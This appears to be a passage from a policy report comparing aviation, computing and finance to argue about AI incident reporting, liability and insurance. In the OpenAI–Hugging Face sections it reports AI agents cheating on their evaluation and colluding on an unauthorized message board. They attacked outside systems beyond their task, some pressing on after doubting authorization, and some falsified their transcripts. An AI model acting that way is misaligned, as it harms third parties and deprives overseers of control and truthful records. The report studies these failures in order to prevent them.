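The process can also break down between the recommendation and the directive. In June 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 burst open over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The crew managed to land. Within weeks, the NTSB recommended changing the door's lock and adding vents to the floor. Instead of issuing a directive, the FAA's head agreed informally with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, that the company would ask airlines to modify the lock. In March 1974 the same kind of door burst open on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris,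 and all 346 people on board died. McDonnell Douglas's records wrongly showed that the company had made the modifications to that plane.

At the time, the NTSB was part of the Transportation Department, which also contained the FAA, so its investigators could end up blaming their own department for an accident. At the end of 1974 Congress voted to take the board out of the department, reasoning that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other agency. The separation took effect in April 1975. The board still couldn't issue orders, but the department now had to answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. That made it harder to replace a directive with an informal agreement that nobody else knew about.

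### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington when a controller cleared it for the approach. The crew took this to mean they could safely descend to 1,800 feet. The controller assumed they would stay above the hills until they had passed them. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier. The crew had told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

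The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975 so that such warnings would reach everyone. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by the former UN official and pilot Gabriel Accascina, describes using the system. Accascina once clipped the corner of restricted airspace because another radio call drowned out part of the controller's instruction. The controller had said to remain clear, and Accascina heard a clearance. Nothing happened, but the same confusion could have caused a collision on a busier day, so Accascina filed a report.

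Such a report goes to experienced pilots and controllers who work for NASA. They warn the FAA about any urgent hazards they find and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details and send back the part of the form that carried the reporter's name, date-stamped as proof of filing. After that, NASA can't reveal who filed the report, even if someone demands it. The text goes into a public database, and NASA reprints instructive cases in a free bulletin, *CALLBACK*.

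The FAA waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though it may still put the violation on record. According to TinyFish (2026), an AI company's website, the waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders.

A rough calculation shows why pilots respond to these features. Suppose a violation carries a 60-day suspension, and there is a 10% chance that the FAA will learn of it from radar or a controller. A pilot who stays silent loses 6 days on average. If she confesses to the FAA without any protection, she loses all 60. If she instead reports confidentially to NASA, the average stays at 6, so reporting neither hurts nor helps her. With the waiver, the average falls to almost zero, so she is better off reporting. According to TinyFish, pilots and others have filed over a million reports, and no reporter's identity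 has ever been compromised.

The share of near misses that people report matters a great deal. If an event of some kind ends in a crash with probability c, and someone reports it with probability r when it doesn't, the chance that the crash comes before the first report is about

c / (c + r)

for small values of c. Suppose one such event in 300 ends in a crash. If pilots report 1% of the near misses, there is a 25% chance that the crash comes first. If they report 10%, the chance is about 3%.

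Voluntary reports are a poor measure of how often incidents happen. Pilots who have broken a rule have more reason to file than pilots who merely saw something odd, and a rise in reports may only mean that more people have heard of the waiver of penalties for those who file.

### The accident record

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of US regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions, reports that the risk of dying on a US airline flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. A crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, and US airlines then went almost sixteen years without another major fatal crash.

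It's hard to tell how much of this to credit to reporting. Over the same years, engines became more reliable, training in crew coordination improved, and new systems warned pilots about terrain and other aircraft. The FAA itself credits new aircraft and regulations for part of the 83% figure. Every US pilot gained access to ASRS at the same time, so there was no comparison group. Fatal crashes are also so rare that one more or less can change the trend. Some of these other improvements also depended on reports. Engineers are more likely to build a better terrain warning, for instance, if they know how often crews descend too early.

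Reports also prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. On January 29, 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that airliners and helicopters had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other there 85 times in just over three years. The FAA had the records but restricted the helicopter route only after the collision.

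### Reviews and disclosure in computing and finance

Many software companies hold a blameless postmortem after an outage. The engineers involved write down what happened and when, what they knew at each point, and which changes would prevent a repeat. The company agrees not to punish honest mistakes. If it fired an engineer for typing the wrong command, the next engineer to make a mistake would hide it, and a single command could still do the same damage.

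GitLab, a service that stores programmers' code, published a famous incident report in 2017. A tired engineer trying to repair a copy of the main database had deleted the original. The staff discovered that none of the company's five backup methods had worked properly, and they recovered most of the data only because the same engineer had happened to make a copy about six hours earlier. The report did not name the engineer. No law required GitLab to publish it, and a company that investigates itself can leave out whatever embarrasses its managers.

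Computing has a stricter custom for security flaws. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes it after a set period, which is 90 days for Google's Project Zero. The delay gives the maker time to fix the flaw before criminals learn of it, and the deadline stops the maker from ignoring it.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed extending this custom to AI. Some developers' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which can deter researchers from looking for flaws. The paper therefore asks developers to promise not to act against researchers who look in good faith. Even willing researchers may not know where to send a report, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Developers often have several inboxes,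 and a report sent to one developer doesn't reach the others.

Finance investigates its disasters thoroughly but seldom publishes near misses. Many banks record them internally, and some share anonymous figures on their losses, but nothing in finance is as open as the ASRS database. Some of this secrecy is justified because, unlike in aviation, news of a near miss can itself cause a disaster by leading depositors to withdraw their money. Silicon Valley Bank announced on March 8, 2023, that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital, and the run began the next day. Banks could still publish near misses after a delay and without names, as ASRS does, though readers might recognize a large bank from the details.

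### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first AI incident to receive something like an aviation investigation. OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It ran thousands of AI agents separately and did not intend them to reach the internet or each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

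One agent found a place where others could read its messages and asked for help. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the expected answers. But they believed OpenAI's grading program would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they hoped to learn at Hugging Face how to fool the program. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

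Many agents recognized that they were going beyond their task. OpenAI describes one that paused because it thought the attack was unauthorized, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The agents took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. On July 19 an alarm revealed that agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own systems. The next day the company connected this to the Hugging Face intrusion, and on July 21 it told the public.

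In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know this. They repaired the affected system, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's information only had to be shared within the company, whereas United's warning about the approach to Dulles had to reach people outside the airline. That warning also came six weeks before the crash and failed to reach the people who needed it.

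OpenAI has since changed its rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. For the most severe alarms, staff should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule resembles an airworthiness directive, but it binds only OpenAI.

### How METR investigated

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They interviewed nine researchers and published their report on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

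The visits improved the evidence considerably. OpenAI had initially supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 from a broader search, some of which METR already had. METR estimates that the final set covers a bit over 90% of what agents did on the message board. METR praised OpenAI's openness and thought the exercise set an excellent precedent.

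METR, however, worked under tighter restrictions than the NTSB. It agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which left out how well the safeguards had worked, how the behavior arose in training and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would help. OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warning signs in May and the later break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR said the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Unlike the NTSB, which doesn't need an invitation to investigate, METR worried that its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and it says this affected some of its judgment calls in drafting and editing.

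The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR checked samples by hand and found errors that it had missed for some time. Since models tend to share blind spots, a copy of Sol may overlook some of what another copy did. A second review by another developer's model would have been useful.

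The US government once had a computer security body that was closer to the NTSB. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2021, published a harsh report on Microsoft's security in 2024. But it couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members during an investigation in January 2025. After the Hugging Face attack, experts called for a new federal investigative agency (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*, 2026). A bipartisan bill would create a review board for both cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026).

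### What other developers disclosed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, about one in 23,500, in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left a connection open. The models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. One model continued after recognizing that its target was real, while the newest stopped.

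Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-in. These break-ins might still be unknown if OpenAI had not published its disclosure. This is the best evidence so far that publishing AI incidents helps other companies find their own.

In early August, after a press report, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (Fortune, 2026). Irregular had run that test too. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular told Reuters this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. OpenAI reported a similar case, and Google eventually did too. One contractor's mistake had thus affected four of the largest AI developers, and none of them could have recognized this common-cause failure from its own records alone.

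Google had known about its incidents since July but disclosed them only in September, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. It explained that its model had done no harm and had stopped each intrusion once it identified the target as real (Willison, 2026). By aviation's standards, the lack of harm is a reason to report, because people can learn from such an event before anyone gets hurt. The UK's AI Security Institute took that approach. In late July, agents in its tests tried and failed to trick real people into accepting malicious code, and it published a detailed account about a week later.

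OpenAI's record is mixed. It disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it. But according to Nolan (2026), it confirmed that its agents had hijacked a German wiki only after Reuters reported it. Outside researchers revealed that its agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May.

### The SAFE proposal

On August 4, 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, published a draft plan for a reporting system called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names ASRS as a model. Members would report certain near misses, as well as cases in which an AI system enters someone else's systems without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects it shouldn't.

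| | ASRS | SAFE, as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Individual pilots, controllers and other staff | Mostly organizations |
| Who receives reports? | NASA | SAFE itself |
| How soon? | Within 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | Within four business days |
| Are names removed? | Yes, before publication | Planned |
| What legal protection? | Waiver of FAA penalties for accidental violations | None |
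| What does the public see? | A database and a bulletin | A preliminary report within 30 days "when appropriate", and general recommendations |

The deadlines are reasonable. Members would also have to tell affected organizations as soon as possible and report on repairs within 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Google would not have met the deadlines, but Anthropic would have, since it found its incidents on a Friday, told Irregular and began contacting the victims the following Monday, and published that Thursday. But a deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would not have exposed Anthropic's April break-in any sooner, because nobody knew about it until July.

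SAFE is strongest on evidence. Members would preserve an agent's instructions, actions and permissions, and a record of the tools it used. Justin Boitano of Nvidia, one of the companies behind the draft, compared the software that connects an agent to its tools to a flight recorder, because it can observe everything the agent does. The comparison is optimistic, because this recorder would have to withstand tampering by the agent as well as crashes. Some of the agents in the July attack put great effort into falsifying their own transcripts.

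The draft's largest gap is legal protection. TinyFish quotes it as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so the records that a company preserves for SAFE could help someone sue it. Republican state attorneys general had already asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face attack. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. That is encouraging, but supporting a draft is much easier for a company than handing over its records of a serious incident.

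Justin Philip Flores, replying to Accascina's article, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer of break-ins. Lawmakers might accept something narrower, like the aviation waiver, which excludes accidents and deliberate violations and doesn't stop victims from suing. A similar waiver for AI would have given OpenAI no protection over Hugging Face, but it would have protected a company that reported a failed escape.

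Flores's other objection is harder to answer. Controllers can see an aircraft stray without any report from the pilot, but often only the developer can see what its agents did. If the chance of discovery in the earlier example were zero instead of 10%, the pilot would risk nothing by staying silent, and the waiver would give her no reason to report. Embedded evaluators with access to the developer's records would raise the chance of discovery. Some reports could also be made compulsory, as accident reports are in aviation. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends this for AI, with the reports going to an independent outside body.

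SAFE has no outside custodian like NASA. The Linux Foundation says the system should have independent governance and no single vendor should control its findings, but governments would take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina wants public institutions to help define what counts as an incident and the lessons to be published by default, even when the reports stay confidential. A company could correct errors in what SAFE planned to publish, but it would not be the only judge of whether publication was safe.

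A custodian outside the industry could also accept reports from individuals. Nolan recounts that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the attack on the German wiki for weeks. An airline pilot who knew about a safety problem could have reported it to NASA without asking her employer.

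## Liability, insurance and who pays for failure

Rule-makers have to know beforehand what to require or forbid, but courts don't, because they make a company pay for harm it has already caused. Before July 2026, few legislators would have thought of a rule to stop AI agents in a hacking test from leaving each other messages. But a developer that expects to pay for its agents' break-ins has a reason to look for such hazards, and it knows its systems better than any legislator does. Liability therefore works best when the party that can most easily prevent a harm also pays for it.

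### Negligence and strict liability

Under the rule of negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a monitoring tool costs $1 million a year and would prevent a break-in that has a 10% yearly chance of doing $20 million of damage. A company that doesn't buy it is negligent, because it saves $1 million by exposing others to an average loss of $2 million.

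Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay for any injuries the animal causes. Strict liability would also give the company a reason to buy the monitoring tool, since the tool costs $1 million and the company would otherwise expect to pay $2 million.

A court needs to know more to apply negligence than to apply strict liability. In a negligence case, the victim usually has to show what the company should have done, and with a technology a few months old, neither the victim nor the judge may know what was possible. Under strict liability, the company decides which precautions are worth taking and pays for any harm that remains, even if it took every sensible one. A company whose product does more harm than good therefore has a reason to withdraw it,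 but companies may also withdraw useful products if most of the benefit goes to other people.

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate for AI agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk, since the victims of a careful company would then get nothing. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes using the old doctrine of strict liability for ultrahazardous activities, under which people who use explosives, for example, pay for the damage they cause even if they were careful. The doctrine fits AI imperfectly because courts mostly reserve it for uncommon activities that cause physical harm, whereas AI is in everyday use and a computer break-in mostly harms data and businesses. A court might apply it more readily to a narrower activity, such as testing how well a model can hack.

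Strict liability could also curtail open-source AI, as Kahn warns. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor or recall the copies that strangers run, but might have to pay for the harm those copies cause.

### Airlines and their passengers

Aviation comes close to strict liability. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, which covers most international flights, an airline must compensate passengers injured or killed in an accident on board, whether or not it was at fault, up to a limit that is currently a little over $200,000 each. It can avoid liability for damages above that limit only by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else alone was to blame. The convention also requires airlines to carry adequate insurance.

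A family can therefore claim without knowing why the aircraft crashed, which spares them the hardest part of most lawsuits. If the cause was a faulty part, the airline can sue the manufacturer, and it has the engineers and records to prove its case. Nobody can say how much the rule has contributed to safety, because it changed for nearly all airlines at about the same time as many other things changed.

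The convention does not cover manufacturers, so the families of those killed on the 737 MAX had to sue Boeing in ordinary courts. Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian Airlines crash in 2021, but the first jury verdict, for about $28 million, came in November 2025, more than six years after the crash. The MAX crisis cost Boeing over $20 billion, mostly because airlines couldn't fly the aircraft. Liability gives a company a reason to look for hazards but doesn't ensure that it finds them. Boeing had enough money to pay and a strong financial reason to avoid the crashes, yet it misjudged how pilots would respond to a faulty sensor.

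### Bank managers and card fraud

When a company pays for a failure, the money comes from its shareholders, and the managers responsible may already have left. Since 2016, British regulators have therefore required banks to name the senior manager responsible for each important part of the business. They can fine that manager personally if something goes wrong there and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts for weeks. In April 2023, a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620. The threat of such a fine may make managers more careful, but a fine that comes five years after the failure is a slow correction.

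The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adopts half of this idea. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities for serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. However, the code binds companies and does not create fines for individuals.

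Finance also has unusually clear rules on who bears the losses from card fraud. US law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorized credit card use to $50, so banks have good reason to detect stolen cards. The security engineer Ross Anderson compared this with Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, where customers who disputed a cash withdrawal often had to prove that the bank was wrong. In his account, British banks spent more on security than American banks, but less effectively, because staff who could blame the customer grew careless. The two countries differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

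In October 2015, the US card networks changed who paid for counterfeit card fraud. If a customer presented a chip card and the shop could not read chips, the shop usually bore the loss instead of the bank. Shops bought new terminals, and Visa reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% by March 2019 at those that had upgraded. Some criminals moved to online fraud, which chips do not prevent.

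AI agents that spend money reopen the question of who pays when a transaction goes wrong. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the customer. The bank therefore has less reason to improve the agent than to prevent credit card fraud, for which US law limits the customer's liability to $50.

### Software sold "as is"

Software companies have mostly avoided liability through contracts. A typical license provides the program "as is" and limits the seller's liability to roughly what the customer paid. Courts usually enforce such terms between businesses, and people outside the contract who lose only money often have no claim.

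The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 showed how little a seller may owe when its product fails. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover 10% to 20%. Delta Air Lines put its loss at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract limited any liability to single-digit millions of dollars. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed its claim of gross negligence to proceed, since contracts often can't exclude liability for that.

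Disclaimers of liability for software failures have some justification. Volunteers would not give away software if one bug could cost them their houses, and a large customer can often prepare for outages more cheaply than the seller can prevent them all. But customers can't inspect the code of a program like CrowdStrike's, and disclaimers leave the seller, who can inspect it, with the least to lose if it fails.

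### Companies that can't pay

A company can't lose more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a company will therefore treat any liability larger than its assets as if it were only as large as its assets. Suppose a company worth $10 billion could cause $100 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $500 million a year would cut the yearly chance of this from 2% to 1%. The precaution is worth

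1% × $100 billion = $1 billion to society

1% × $10 billion = $100 million to the company

Society would gain twice what the precaution costs, but the company would gain only a fifth of that cost, so it does not take the precaution. Under strict liability, the company would need to be worth at least $50 billion for its own gain to cover the cost.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, because a company that takes proper care is not liable. In the example, the precaution would cut the company's expected loss from 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million a year, to nothing. That saving still doesn't justify spending $500 million, but the precaution would be worthwhile for any company worth more than $25 billion. Judges have less to decide under strict liability, but negligence gives a company of limited means a stronger reason to be careful.

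The calculation assumes that companies care only about their average losses, but managers also fear for their jobs and reputations. Google and Meta are worth far more than $50 billion, so the argument applies most strongly to startups and to subsidiaries that a parent company has deliberately left with few assets.

Character.ai, a small startup whose chatbots play fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while facing large legal claims. A Florida mother had sued it in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families followed, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The company settled five cases earlier in 2026. It also directed users to mental health resources and stopped open-ended chats for users under 18, apparently because of the lawsuits. When it filed, it had assets of between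 $50 million and $100 million, though investors had once valued it at $1 billion. Disney offered $20 million for some of its intellectual property. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and it also faced much larger competitors. Families whose claims remain open will have to share what is left with its other creditors.

Companies can also escape paying when victims don't sue. If victims discover and prove only a quarter of the harm a company does, it expects to pay for only that quarter. Courts could multiply the damages by four, but that doesn't help if the company can't pay even the original amount. Harm from AI agents is particularly hard to discover, since even the victims of a break-in may not notice it. Kahn describes an Anthropic agent that tried to complete visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false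 tip about a murder. Anthropic didn't tell the governments involved until months later, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in its own logs.

Even a victim who knows about the harm may not know whom to sue. One company may train a model, another build an agent from it, and a third deploy the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem and argue that agents leave each company knowing even less about the others. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, each company can plausibly blame the other two, and the hospital may be unable to get the evidence to show who is at fault.

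### What insurers will cover

Insurance can fix the problem of limited assets, but few companies would buy enough unless it were compulsory. In the example above, full cover for a $100 billion harm with a 2% yearly chance would cost at least $2 billion a year. Without insurance, the company would lose only $200 million a year on average, so nine tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

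If the law required full cover and the insurer could check for the precaution, the premium would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion once the company took it, so the company would spend the $500 million. If the insurer couldn't check, the premium would be the same either way and the company would have no reason to spend anything. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) therefore concluded that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to reduce it when they can't. He also warned that such requirements can keep out small firms whose activities are worthwhile.

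Insurers can act as overseers when they can observe how careful their clients are. In the nineteenth century, insurers of steam boilers sent engineers to inspect them. More recently, after heavy losses to ransomware, many cyber insurers refused to cover companies whose staff could log in with only a password. An insurer of frontier AI would need much the same access as an embedded evaluator, and staff who could judge what they saw.

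Insurers also have to be able to pay. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million because of an AI system. If the losses are independent, an insurer that covers all of them can expect about 100 claims a year, and the total will exceed 130 less than once in 500 years. It can charge each customer a little over $10,000 and be fairly safe. Now suppose all 10,000 use the same model, and once in a hundred years a fault in it costs each of them $1 million. The average yearly loss is still $100 million, but the insurer would owe $10 billion all at once. A safe premium for this kind of common-cause failure would have to cover the cost of keeping $10 billion in reserve.

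Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W.R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for almost any use of AI. Others sell new cover: Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the startup Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by faulty chatbots. A newer firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits AI agents against its own standard before they are insured. These products cover ordinary failures at individual businesses, where insurers can soon learn from claims whether their prices are right, but they do little about a catastrophe of a kind that has never happened.

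The US nuclear industry has a partial solution for harms too large for any insurer. Each operator buys as much private insurance as it can, about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute, up to roughly $16 billion in total. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their reactors. The operators owe nothing above that total, so the public still bears the risk of the worst accidents. Frontier AI developers could form a similar pool, though competitors that keep their methods secret would find it hard to judge each other's safety.

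### Lawsuits over AI agents

*When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (AFP, 2026) says the Hugging Face attack raised a novel legal question. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is still legally unsettled.

The first lawsuit will not settle who pays, because the plaintiff is not asking for money. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on September 29, 2026, under California's computer-access law. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, the group wants only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Laws against hacking are generally written for a person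 who knew what he was doing, so the court may have to decide whether an agent's knowledge counts as its developer's.

A negligence claim would avoid that question and depend instead on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models were running with reduced safeguards to allow full testing of their hacking ability. AFP reports that the developers had not anticipated the escape, but a plaintiff would point to the warning signs that one of OpenAI's own teams had seen in May.

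Politicians have acted ahead of the courts. After Anthropic disclosed the visa and police incidents, the White House ordered frontier AI companies to report known incidents and help affected organizations repair the damage, according to Kahn. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the Senate hearing, summarized his view of liability as "if you break it, you pay for it". In 2025, he and Senator Dick Durbin had introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people harmed by them sue in federal court.

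All these approaches need a defendant. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) points out that corporate liability doesn't reach agents with no owner, and calls for a kind of credit system for agents. Lopez founded the AI Rights Institute and has a broader interest in the legal standing of AI, but the gap is real, because someone could start an agent on rented computers, pay in cryptocurrency and disappear.

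### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU has gone furthest in writing AI into liability law. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable if a defect in the agent harms someone, even if the company was not at fault. The victim must prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused damage. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

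Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive, because only individuals can. The directive also applies only once a company has put a product on the market or into service, and OpenAI's agents were still in testing. It covers injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and loss of private data. As ActuIA points out, it does not cover lost money, so a customer whose agent makes a bad investment will need another legal basis for a claim.

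The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help victims with claims based on fault. Under the directive, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

This summer's break-ins have revived the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in the European Parliament. Socialists want the directive back, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," she said. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But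 the Act mainly lets regulators fine companies, and fines don't compensate the people harmed. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said several members of Parliament now see gaps in protection for people and businesses when companies' experiments go wrong.

### Liability and regulation

In *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*, Abraham and his fellow law professor Catherine Sharkey argue for relying mainly on the courts. A judge can apply the general duty of reasonable care to a new technology, whereas a regulator usually has to write a new rule first. Lawsuits can also bring out internal documents that no regulator had thought to request. But a judge can act only after someone has been harmed and has sued, and the families in the Boeing case waited years for a verdict.

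In a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell explained when liability or regulation works better. Liability has the advantage when companies know much more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them. Regulation has the advantage when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape being sued. Frontier AI developers know far more than any agency, but the worst harms would exceed most companies' assets, and their cause might be hard to prove. That suggests relying on liability for faulty chatbots and ordinary break-ins, and adding direct rules for catastrophes.

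Amodei takes a similar position in a passage of his November essay quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that regulation should add to existing liability without weakening it, and that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also argues that liability is not enough on its own. Mowshowitz agrees, because he thinks the incentives don't line up. Turning down legal protection is notable for the head of an AI company, but Amodei accepts liability for failing to take reasonable care. Under his proposal, someone harmed by a careful company would still bear the loss.

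Some proposals would protect companies from lawsuits if they meet a standard. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would shield AI developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about how the systems work. Supporters argue that a company that follows the rules should not have to guess what a jury will think of those rules years later. Protection could also persuade companies to accept a standard they would otherwise resist.

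Regulatory approval can prevent injured people from suing a manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally can't sue under state law over the design of a medical device that has been through the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process. If aviation had the same rule, the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX might have protected Boeing from claims by the families of crash victims, even though the agency's review had gaps.

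Such a shield is riskier the faster a technology changes. A company that is safe from lawsuits once it meets the standard has no financial reason to look for hazards the standard leaves out, which are the hazards where liability is most useful. If regulators take three years to update a standard, companies could knowingly use outdated precautions for three years and still be protected. To reward compliance, legislators could instead let courts treat it as evidence of reasonable care, as American courts already do in many negligence cases, or make the protection expire unless regulators renew it. A narrower protection, like the penalty waiver for pilots who report their mistakes, would leave victims free to sue.

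## How long oversight takes to adapt, and what makes it adapt

A regulator that takes three years to update a standard is not unusually slow. US airlines had until the end of 1993 to install equipment that helps prevent mid-air collisions, 37 years after the crash that prompted its development. But overseers can also move fast. US exchanges began pausing trading in volatile stocks within weeks of the 2010 flash crash.

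### The four parts of a lag

The time between the first sign of a problem and a working remedy has four parts:

1. Noticing lasts until the overseer learns of the problem. One of Anthropic's models broke into an outside system in April 2026, and the company found out in July.
2. Diagnosing lasts until someone knows what went wrong and what would prevent it. US regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation of the flash crash.
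3. Deciding lasts until someone with authority adopts a remedy.
4. Putting into effect lasts until the remedy works where the problem arises. Google proposed in March 2017 to stop trusting Symantec's certificates, but Chrome did not reject the last of them until October 2018.

Saving a month on any part shortens the lag by a month, but a tool that speeds up one part may not speed up the others. Detecting a problem within seconds is of little use if the repair takes four years. The parts can also overlap, or start again if the first remedy is faulty.

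### Collision-avoidance equipment

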